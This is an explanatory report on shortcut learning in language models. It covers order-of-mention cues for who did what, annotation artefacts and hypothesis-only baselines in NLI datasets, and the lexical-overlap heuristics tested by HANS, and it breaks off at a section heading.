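# Word-order shortcuts in language models: when the order of mention stands in for meaning

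## What a shortcut is, and what word order normally tells a reader

"The lawyer saved the author" and "The author was saved by the lawyer" describe the same event, in which the lawyer does the saving. The sentences differ in their order of mention, the sequence in which a text names its participants, events or facts. Most English sentences about an action start with whoever acts, so a reader who always took the first person named for the rescuer would usually be right, but would mistake the author for the rescuer in the second sentence.

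A language model, a program that learns to process and produce text from a very large amount of it, can pick up the same habit. Researchers call this a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the usual data because some cue accompanies the right answer, and that fails when the cue appears without it. A cue is any feature of the text (a word, a punctuation mark, a position) that could be used to guess the answer. Order of mention is one such cue, and a model can use it to guess who did what, which of two events came first, or which one caused the other.

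Linguists call the participant who performs an action the agent and the one who undergoes it the patient. Huber, Küntay and colleagues (2026) call them the "doer" and the "undergoer" in *The Agent Preference in Ontogeny*. The lawyer is the agent in both sentences above, so the active sentence is agent-first and the passive one is patient-first. A passive also moves the agent into a phrase with "by", which the speaker can drop. For example, "Mary was hired by the manager", from *Patient-related constraints on get- and be-passive uses in English*, can be shortened to "Mary was hired". The lawyer and the author come from *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, for which Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote 94 sentences of this kind about events in which either person could plausibly have acted on the other.

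### How a model can acquire a shortcut

Nobody programs a language model with a rule for finding the agent of a sentence. The model is a large network of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine its output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as adjusting these weights when the model makes mistakes. The basic training task for a language model is to predict the next word of a text, or a missing one. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions with correct answers or people's judgements of its replies. Both stages reward outputs without specifying how the model should arrive at them.

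Two different rules can fit the same training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned where the shapes appeared rather than what they looked like. Sorting by position and sorting by shape both fit every training picture, so, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, the network could not have inferred from those pictures which rule its makers intended.

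Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on a fresh sample of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule would still work. A rule that fails on the training data is not a solution, and one that fits the training data but fails on such a sample has overfitted. A high score on an ordinary test set, drawn at random from the same pool as the training data, is therefore no evidence against a shortcut. The term has since shifted a little. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) apply it to a correlation in the training data that may not hold later. This report follows Geirhos and colleagues in applying it to the rule that exploits the correlation.

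### Why order is a harder case than an irrelevant cue

A good image classifier should ignore where a star appears in a picture, because location doesn't change what the shape is. But a language model shouldn't ignore English word order, because order can change who did what to whom. "The author saved the lawyer" and "The lawyer saved the author" use the same words to describe different rescues.

Psychologists who study sentence comprehension rate a cue by its availability (how often it is present) and its reliability (how often it points to the correct role when present), as *German Children's Use of Word Order and Case Marking* explains. English word order is both highly available and highly reliable, so English-speaking adults tend to take the first noun phrase for the agent. Italian and German speakers have less reason to do so, and rely more on word endings, agreement and whether the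 noun refers to something alive. In the English speech to children that Huber and colleagues analysed, 76.5% of the utterances with two-participant verbs began with the agent. Many of the exceptions were questions such as "What are you doing?" and commands such as "look at this!", which don't mention the agent. The figure for Turkish, whose speakers often leave the agent out, was 43.0%.

The cue is therefore good evidence and incomplete evidence at once. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, have a precise way to put this, with two quantities borrowed from the theory of causation:

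- The probability of necessity. Take a text that has the feature and the label (the correct answer), and change the feature while leaving the rest alone. How likely is the label to change?
- The probability of sufficiency. Take a text that has neither, and put the feature in. How likely is the label to appear?

The name of a film's director is low on both necessity and sufficiency when the task is to decide whether a review is favourable. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change the verdict, so a model should ignore such a feature. In their example of a feature that does matter, the premise is that a price differential compounds over time, and the hypothesis, "The differential will not grow", contradicts it. If the "not" is blanked out, nobody can tell whether the sentences conflict. But many sentences containing "not" contradict nothing. The word is therefore necessary but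 not sufficient, and a model goes wrong only when it relies on the word and neglects the surrounding text.

Joshi and colleagues tested punctuation, negation and word overlap, not the order of nouns, but order closely fits their second description. Swapping the two nouns changes the agent, so order is necessary. It is not sufficient, because the agent also depends on the verb form and the rest of the grammar. With "was saved by", for example, the agent is the second noun.

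*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) discusses two definitions of a "spurious" cue. Under the first, every correlation between a single input feature and the label is spurious, so word order is as spurious as the director's name. Under the second, a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation, so word order doesn't qualify, because it helps determine who did what. The second definition seems more useful here because it treats word order as a legitimate cue and faults only the rule that uses nothing else.

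The distinction also determines how to test a model. For the director's name, the experimenter changes the name and checks that the answer stays the same. With word order, a model would fail that test by answering correctly, since the answer ought to change when the nouns swap places. For necessary features, Joshi and colleagues recommend holding the cue fixed and changing the context so that the correct answer changes. The drawback is that the new context brings new difficulties. The researchers fine-tuned the model RoBERTa-large to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on pairs that shared nearly all their words but in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. It got 93.6% right on pairs from the ordinary evaluation data and 56.2% on pairs from a challenge set rich in passives and other rarer constructions. The cue was the same in both sets, and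 some of the gap may be due to the model's unfamiliarity with the grammar.

### One thousand sentences

Suppose a test has 1,000 sentences like the ones about the lawyer, 900 active and 100 passive, and asks who performed the action in each. The rule "the first noun is the agent" gets all the active sentences right and all the passive ones wrong, so it scores 90% and looks mostly competent. On a balanced set, with 500 of each, the same rule scores 50%, which is no better than guessing.

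| | First noun is the agent | Right on actives, guesses on passives | Combines order with verb form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 actives | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 passives | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| All 1,000 | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Balanced set, 500 of each | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The middle column matters because a model could score 95% overall while guessing at random on every passive, and readers couldn't tell from the overall score.

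The proportions are invented but plausible. *Effects of individual differences in text exposure on sentence comprehension* (Stoops and Montag, 2023) gives counts per million words for passives and for simple active sentences with an object. A corpus of written English had 30,641 actives and 10,533 passives, while a corpus of speech had 5,054 and 404. If these were the only two kinds of sentence, the first-noun rule would be right about 74% of the time in writing and 93% in speech. Language models learn mostly from writing, where on these figures about one sentence in four would contradict the rule, so a lack of counterexamples doesn't explain why a model uses it.

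### The four-cell test

A balanced set shows that a model is using the rule, but not what kind of mistake it is making. Identifying the mistake requires a decoupled test, in which the cue and the correct answer vary independently. With two people and one action, the test has four cells, because either the lawyer or the author can be mentioned first and either can save the other.

| Sentence | Agent | Answer from the first-noun rule | Answer from a model that ignores order and favours lawyers |
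|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author. | lawyer | lawyer (right) | lawyer (right) |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | lawyer | author (wrong) | lawyer (right) |
| The lawyer was saved by the author. | author | lawyer (wrong) | lawyer (wrong) |
| The author saved the lawyer. | author | author (right) | lawyer (wrong) |

The first-noun rule predicts 100%, 0%, 0% and 100% down the rows. The zeros matter because a model that merely guessed on passives would score near 50% on them. A model that gets nearly all of them wrong must be consistently following some cue.

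Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) report a real result of this kind in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, although they crossed order in training with order in testing and asked about causes instead of agents. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on statements about the timing of made-up, numbered events. Two versions of the training data conveyed the same facts, but one always named the earlier event first ("X preceded Y") and the other always named it second ("Y followed X"). They then tested whether the model would identify X as the cause of Y, with the options in either order. After training with X first, it was right in 92.59% of cases when the test wording also put X first and in 1.85% when it put Y first. After training with Y first, the figures were 0% and 100%, respectively.

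In the English grid, the order and the agent together determine the verb form, so the patient-first cells are the passive ones, and a failure there could be a problem with passives rather than with order. German, Turkish and Japanese can put the patient first without a passive, by marking its role with a case ending or a particle. In *ROLECUE*, Abtahi and Maksud (2026) used these three languages along with English, Korean and Bangla to test models that take images as well as text, varying noun order and role independently. They interpret failure on both orders as a sign of a general problem, such as not recognising the action, not understanding the sentence, or saying yes to everything. Only success on agent-first sentences combined with failure on patient-first ones points to an order shortcut.

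### Two failures that resemble it

Ignoring word order altogether is nearly the opposite of the order shortcut, though the two are easy to confuse because both are bad parsing. The two active sentences in the grid contain the same words, so a model that ignores order must give the same answer to both, and one of those answers will be wrong. The same is true of the two passives. Such a model scores 50% on actives and 50% on passives, whichever person it picks, while the first-noun rule scores 100% on actives and 0% on passives.

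Ignoring word order does surprisingly little damage in ordinary text. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, took verbs with their subjects and objects from real sentences, stripped the grammatical endings, shuffled the order and asked people which noun was the agent. English speakers were right about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%. The words "dog", "bone" and "chew", for example, are enough to tell a reader which one does the chewing. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammatical cues such as word order are necessary in at most 10–15% of naturally occurring sentences, which may help explain why models trained on scrambled text lose so little on many tasks. The cues are needed in sentences like "Ray helped Lu", where either person could be the helper. The lawyer and the author therefore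 make better test material than the dog and the bone, with which a model could pass all the plausible cells on word meaning alone.

The other failure concerns position in the prompt, the text a user gives the model, rather than word order within a sentence. Many models favour a certain position, such as the first answer option in a list, whatever appears there. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, using a standard multiple-choice exam. They placed every correct answer at option A, then every one at B, and so on, and took the gap between a model's best and worst scores. With five worked examples in the prompt, the small model Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 56.9 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 2.2 points in the same set-up and 8.1 in its worst set-up on the English exam. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no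 position bias.

Those numbers are encouraging, but they concern a different problem. Reordering the options doesn't change which one is correct, so an ideal model would ignore an option's position, just as it would ignore the director's name. Ignoring the order of the nouns in a sentence, however, would be a defect. A model could stop relying on the position of options and still misuse the order of nouns.

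A careless test can still confuse a preference for option A with reliance on the first noun. If the answer options always follow the order in which the sentence names the people, a model that always picks A will match the first-noun rule, getting every active sentence right and every passive one wrong. To prevent this, Abtahi and Maksud ask each question twice with the labels reversed, so that "A" means the person in red the first time and the person in blue the second. Where a model's numerical preference between A and B is available, they average the two results, which cancels any constant pull towards a letter. Where the model returns only an answer, both answers must pick the same person or the item counts as wrong. Reversing the labels makes a model that always answers "A" name a different person each time, while one that relies on the first noun names the same person both times.

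## Annotation artefacts: labels that leak from the way data was written

The wording of an item, like the letter of an answer option, can correlate with the right answer by accident. People who write many items fall into habits, and a habit that goes with one particular answer leaves a pattern in the data that gives the answer away. Researchers call such a pattern an annotation artefact, and they have studied it most closely in the task of natural language inference (NLI).

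An NLI item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", since dogs can't run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise doesn't mention the dogs' age or their reason for running.

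The label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. For example, "The pets are sitting on a couch" would follow from a premise about two cats on a sofa. So if the three labels are equally common, a system that reads only the hypothesis should be right about a third of the time, unless general knowledge helps it guess.

### How crowd workers wrote the data

The dogs come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave to about 2,500 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Each worker saw a photograph's caption, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Pairing the new captions with the originals produced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. The labels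 are good. Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels for each of about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a second dataset, MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten genres of speech and writing, but crowd workers again wrote the hypotheses. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) describes MultiNLI's two test sets, a "matched" one from the same genres as the training data and a "mismatched" one from other genres.

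Each SNLI worker wrote hypotheses for about 76 captions on average, which gave them reason to look for a quick method. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, inferred several such methods from word counts. The hypotheses for one SNLI premise, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", illustrate three of them.

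| Label | Hypothesis | What the worker did | Words that pile up under the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Made the premise vaguer | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, least |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Added a purpose or other detail | because, tall, sad, first, favorite |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Negated something | nobody, no, never, nothing |

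The word "sleeping" shows how workers' writing habits can leak the label. Photo captions mostly describe people and animals doing things they could hardly do asleep, so a worker can contradict almost any caption about a man by writing "The man is sleeping", and can reuse the idea without much thought. Workers seldom have a reason to use "sleeping" in a true caption. The word therefore appears mostly in sentences labelled "contradiction", and a program that counts words can learn to give that answer whenever it appears.

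Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured the leak as p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w), the share of a word's uses that fall under a given label. For a word unrelated to the label, the share would be about a third. Of the 108 uses of "sleeping", 88% were in contradictions, as were all 52 uses of "Nobody". "Tall" was in neutral examples in 93% of its 44 uses, and "instrument" was in entailments in 90% of its 20. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" also always appears with the contradiction label.

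Gururangan and colleagues think the example in the instructions probably primed workers to adopt some of these habits. The example replaces "dogs" with "animals", drops the number, changes the field to "outdoors" and adds "to catch a stick". Hypothesis length is also a clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer, perhaps because adding a detail lengthens a sentence and removing one shortens it.

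None of this makes any single item wrong, which is why checking the labels one at a time didn't reveal the problem.

### Classifiers without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues tested how well labels could be predicted from the hypotheses alone. They trained fastText, a simple text classifier that uses words and pairs of adjacent words, on only the hypotheses and compared it with the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. On SNLI, fastText got 67.0% right, against a baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it got 53.9% right on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, against baselines of about 35%.

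Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten datasets. In some, workers wrote the hypotheses to fit a label. In others, a program produced the pairs, and people either labelled them or had already supplied the judgements behind the labels.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
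| MultiNLI (matched) | Workers wrote them for a given label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled from an older dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Automatic replacement of words | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR, ADD-1, SICK, MPE | Automatic editing or simplification | same as baseline | 42.4% to 85.3% |

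The hypothesis-only network beat the baseline on six of the ten. Relative to the baseline, the gains were largest on the two datasets that workers wrote to order: the network's score was about double the baseline on SNLI and more than half as high again on MultiNLI, against about a third higher on SPR. (The MultiNLI figures are for its development set, and the rest are for test sets.)

A score above the baseline shows that the hypothesis carries information about the label, but the kind of information varies widely. FN+ replaces words automatically, and pairs labelled "not entailed" often contain nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations", so a model can do well by spotting bad grammar. In SPR, the network correctly accepted "Mr. Falls was sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". This required only some knowledge of people and campaigns, not a premise, and relying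 on such knowledge is hardly a fault. The cue word "sleeping" in SNLI is a clearer fault, because nothing about sleep makes a sentence false.

These classifiers are now old, but researchers still use the test. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) runs it with ELECTRA, a pretrained language model.

### Easy and hard items

Models that can read the premise may not exploit a leak in the data. To test whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" items, which fastText got right from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. They then tested three of the strongest NLI models of the time, giving them both sentences. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On matched MultiNLI, the corresponding scores were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%.

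Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on artefacts. The gap is suggestive, but the hard subset probably also collects ambiguous and badly labelled items that any reader would do worse on. DIIN's 72.7% is also still far above chance, so it must have been using some information from the premise.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) found more direct evidence in *Competency Problems*. They gave single words, with no other text in either sentence, to a model fine-tuned on SNLI and recorded the probability it gave each label. The probability of entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for words with a strong statistical link to that label than for weakly linked words. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They warn that one-word inputs are unnatural and that a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

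The cue is also unreliable outside the data that produced it. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained hypothesis-only models on one dataset and tested them on others. With chance at 0.5, a model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.73 on MultiNLI itself, 0.61 on SICK and 0.46 on JOCI. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) makes the same point about negation, which is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

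Deleting the easy items can create new artefacts. If every contradiction that contains "no" is removed, the remaining uses of "no" fall mostly under neutral and entailment, and the word becomes evidence against contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing artefacts across labels instead.

### Why a failed hypothesis-only test doesn't clear a dataset

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argue in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset can contain artefacts even when a hypothesis-only model does no better than chance, because the test can only find patterns in the part of the input that the model receives. They built a dataset to demonstrate this. Each premise and each hypothesis carried a code word, and the two together determined the label: A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction and A with D neutral, while C and E worked the same way with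 other pairings. Neither code word predicted the label alone, so a model given only one of the sentences would stay at chance, but a model given both could score 100% from the code words without understanding any English.

Real data has milder cases. Feng and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model that got 70.1% on SNLI, then added the last noun of the premise to its input. Accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the model now solved 15% of the items that had counted as hard. One hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", and the extra word was "camera". A person would learn nothing from that word, but the model could use it because children in captions tend to smile at cameras, and workers had contradicted such captions by writing that the child was crying.

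An order cue can go undetected in this way. Suppose a dataset pairs each of the premises "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" with each of the hypotheses "The lawyer rescued the author" and "The author rescued the lawyer". Each hypothesis follows from only one of the premises, so a model that sees only the hypothesis, or only the premise, is right half the time. Yet the rule "answer entailment if both sentences name the people in the same order" gets all four pairs right. The rule would fail on the premise "The author was saved by the lawyer", but nothing in the dataset would reveal that. Exposing it requires passive premises, like some in HANS, a challenge set in which each premise contains every word of its hypothesis.

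Researchers still defend new datasets by showing that hypothesis-only models fail on them. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below a random baseline of 33.3%, and takes them as evidence that the data is robust against simple artefacts. I would be cautious about the comparison because the scores are F1, which combines missed answers with false alarms. On three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same answer has an average F1 of about 17%, so a low score may only mean that the model overuses some labels. The test also shows little unless researchers train the model on the dataset's own hypotheses, because a model that is only prompted has had no chance to learn which words go with which label.

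### The dispute over "spurious"

A model shouldn't be able to predict a label from the word "sleeping" alone, but it is harder to say which correlations are objectionable in general. The two definitions of "spurious" introduced earlier come from a dispute over that question, and both can be stated precisely.

Gardner and colleagues proposed the stricter one, which counts every correlation between a single feature and the label as spurious. In what they call a competency problem, no single feature gives any information about the label. Formally, p(y | xᵢ) must be uniform for every feature xᵢ, so each label has probability 1/2 when there are two labels and 1/3 when there are three. They argue that language understanding is a competency problem because meaning depends on how words combine. A film review containing "amazing" is probably favourable because of how reviewers write, but a competent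 reader wouldn't decide on that word alone.

They also model how human bias produces such correlations. Imagine a writer who draws items from a perfectly balanced source, in which half the items with feature xᵢ have label 1 and half have label 0. Whenever the feature comes with label 0, the writer throws the item away with probability r and draws again. For every item with label 1 that survives, 1 − r items with label 0 survive, so the share with label 1 is

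p(y = 1 | xᵢ) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With no bias this is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 when r is 1/2, and to 1 when the writer discards every such item. Collecting more data the same way doesn't lower it and only makes the bias easier to detect.

Detection works by comparing p̂, the share of a word's n uses that fall under a label, with the share p₀ expected without bias:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

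Gardner and colleagues applied this test to SNLI, with a strict threshold because they were testing 28,000 words at once. By my arithmetic, a word with 100 uses fails if about 57% of them fall under one label, while a word with 10,000 uses fails at about 36%. The test catches ordinary words that a list of obvious giveaways would miss, such as "for" and "to" (neutral) and "there" and "near" (entailment). Even such small deviations may matter, since words like these were among those that shifted the model's estimates in the one-word experiment.

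Eisenstein's reply, *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that this definition classes too many correlations as spurious, and proposes an alternative based on counterfactual invariance. A label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature, with everything else fixed, never changes the label. A correlation is spurious in the causal sense when the feature predicts the label even though the label is invariant to it.

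Eisenstein compares the definitions on a toy language of restaurant reviews with three slots: a food, a verb phrase that may be negated ("is" or "isn't"), and an adjective. If the reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a good review, though replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change the verdict. Both definitions count that correlation as spurious. Now suppose that exactly half of the good reviews and half of the bad ones contain "isn't". Then neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the verdict on its own, because half the uses of "delicious" are negated. The data meets Gardner's condition, yet changing either slot reverses the verdict. So whether a feature is informative doesn't determine whether it is relevant. Eisenstein adds that the perfect balance needed to make every feature uninformative would almost never occur in a realistic language, and that deciding which correlations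 are dangerous requires knowledge of the task.

Order of mention behaves like the adjective, and the verb form like the negation. Let the feature be "the lawyer comes first" and the label "the lawyer is the agent", and suppose that a proportion a of the sentences is active, regardless of who comes first. Then p(y | xᵢ) = a, and Gardner's condition holds only if exactly half the sentences are active. In Stoops and Montag's counts of written English, a was about 0.74, so ordinary prose violates the condition about as badly as a balanced dataset would if a biased writer had removed two thirds of its passives, even though no one has removed any. Under the causal definition, a makes no difference, because swapping the nouns changes the agent in both active and passive sentences.

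Gardner and colleagues mostly count single words as features, and they admit that the choice of what counts as "simple" is somewhat arbitrary. Testing single words can miss a shortcut based on word order. For example, in a set where lawyers and authors act equally often, "lawyer", "author", "was" and "by" can all pass the z-test while 74% of the sentences are active and the first-noun rule scores 74%. Someone has to suspect order before the test can detect it, which lends some support to Eisenstein's point about knowing the task.

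The competency condition works better as a rule for building tests than as an account of what a model should learn. The four-cell test with the lawyer and the author satisfies it, so the first-noun rule scores only 50% there. Joshi and colleagues add that the same feature can involve both a legitimate correlation and an artefact. For example, "not" can turn agreement into contradiction, but crowd workers also use it too often.

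### Data written by language models

Developers now often use a language model to write their data, which is cheaper than hiring 2,500 people. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested whether this removes the artefacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and a third of the SNLI training premises, then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the output.

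| Who wrote the hypotheses | Word-counting classifier | Fine-tuned BERT | Sampled labels the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 | 85% | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 94.3% |

Hypotheses written by the models leaked their labels far more than those written by people. GPT-4's data had the most accurate labels and also the worst leak, so checking labels doesn't protect against leaks here either. GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by saying that people were swimming in a pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Some giveaway words came from the example in the prompt, including "There" for GPT-4 and "couch" for Mistral. A BERT classifier trained only on the human hypotheses got 88% on GPT-4's, against 72% on other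 human ones, which suggests that GPT-4's hypotheses contain much the same patterns as the crowd workers', but more consistently.

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, limited the word-counting classifier to the ten most informative words. This classifier exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the model-written datasets, but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

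*Competency Problems* offers a plausible explanation in its model of bias. When many annotators have unrelated habits, those habits partly cancel out, but habits they all pick up from the same instructions remain. A dataset written by one language model is more like the work of a single annotator, because no one else's habits offset the model's own. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately studied raw output from models released in 2023, whereas most published datasets of this kind go through some filtering first. A filter that looks only for giveaway words would still miss a cue that depends on comparing the two sentences, such as matching noun order.

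## Shared words taken as shared meaning

A crude way to compare two sentences is to check whether they use the same words. "The author was saved by the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer saved the author" and entails it. "The author saved the lawyer" also contains all those words, but it reverses who saved whom. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis is right about the passive premise and wrong about the active one.

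McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on NLI data were doing something like this. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* describes three heuristics that such a model might learn and presents a test set on which each fails predictably.

### The three heuristics

Each heuristic tells a model to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis has a certain form:

- Lexical overlap: the hypothesis consists entirely of words from the premise, in any order.
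- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise.
- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. In a parse tree, the diagram of how a sentence's words group into phrases, it is a whole branch.

| Heuristic | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
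| Subsequence | "The artist and the student called the judge" entails "The student called the judge" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" entails "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept" |

The heuristics are nested. If the words of the premise are p₁ to pₙ, lexical overlap applies when every word of the hypothesis is among them. Subsequence applies when the hypothesis is exactly pᵢ to pⱼ for some i and j, so it is a special case of lexical overlap. Constituent also requires pᵢ to pⱼ to form a whole branch of the tree, so it is a special case of subsequence. "The lawyer danced" is a subsequence of the sentence about the senator but not a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and it was the senator who danced. "The lawyer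 visited the doctors" has lexical overlap with its premise but is not a subsequence, because the words are in a different order.

Of the three heuristics, only lexical overlap ignores word order. A model that followed the subsequence or constituent heuristic would take order into account but make mistakes by ignoring the surrounding grammar, such as an "if" before a clause.

All three are attractive rules for a model trained on MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs that fit each heuristic and the pairs that contradict it. (The lexical overlap counts include the subsequence ones, which include the constituent ones.)

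| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Even the 261 exceptions are weaker evidence than they seem, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn that a dropped "not" means contradiction and keep the overlap rule for everything else. That leaves 128 pairs in a training set of 392,702. In at least one of them, the two sentences differ only in word order: "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

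McCoy and colleagues expect any crowdsourced NLI dataset to have the same gap. That seems likely, because a worker asked to contradict a caption will more readily think of a new activity than reuse the caption's words with the people swapped.

### How HANS works

The test set is called HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template pairs a sentence of the form "The N₁ V the N₂" with "The N₂ V the N₁". A program filled each of the 30 templates 1,000 times, producing 30,000 pairs.

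Using templates let the researchers prevent models from reaching the answer in other ways. They chose nouns and verbs that still make sense when the nouns are swapped, as in the sentences about the lawyer and the author. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each construction needed. They also kept the three parts of the test separate, so no hypothesis in the lexical overlap part is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and none in the subsequence part is a complete grammatical unit of it. A model that followed only the constituent heuristic would therefore fail in one part of HANS, while a model that followed lexical overlap would fail in all three.

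HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, where MultiNLI has three, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in these pairs. Given the premise "The judge helped the actor", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, since each may have helped the other, but most readers would take the premise to suggest otherwise. McCoy and colleagues counted both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment. Each label applies to half the pairs, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

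They trained four models on MultiNLI and then tested them. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences without information about word order. ESIM reads each sentence in sequence, and SPINN receives a parse tree along with the words. BERT, the strongest of the four, had first learned from a very large amount of text by filling in missing words and judging whether two sentences belonged together. The table gives each model's accuracy.

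| Model | MultiNLI test | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

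These models almost always gave the answer the heuristics predicted, whether or not it was correct, so they were following a rule rather than guessing. For DA and ESIM, the rule looks like plain lexical overlap, which predicts failure in all three parts.

BERT's results fit the hierarchy less well. It scored lower on the subsequence pairs (4%) than on the constituent pairs (16%), although the subsequence heuristic also covers the constituent pairs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence templates may be harder, or that BERT follows a broad heuristic and has learned some exceptions to it. BERT was right on half of the pairs in which a word such as "if" or "unless" introduces the clause, which looks like such an exception.

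The sentences are hard for people too. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, even after McCoy and colleagues had discarded the answers of about half of them for failing simple control questions. Three linguists who didn't know the project got 97%. Earlier research had found that crowd workers from the same pool get 92% on MultiNLI. Unlike the models, the workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, getting 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the others right. Someone who relied on shared words would have done much better on the entailed pairs.

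### When the nouns trade places

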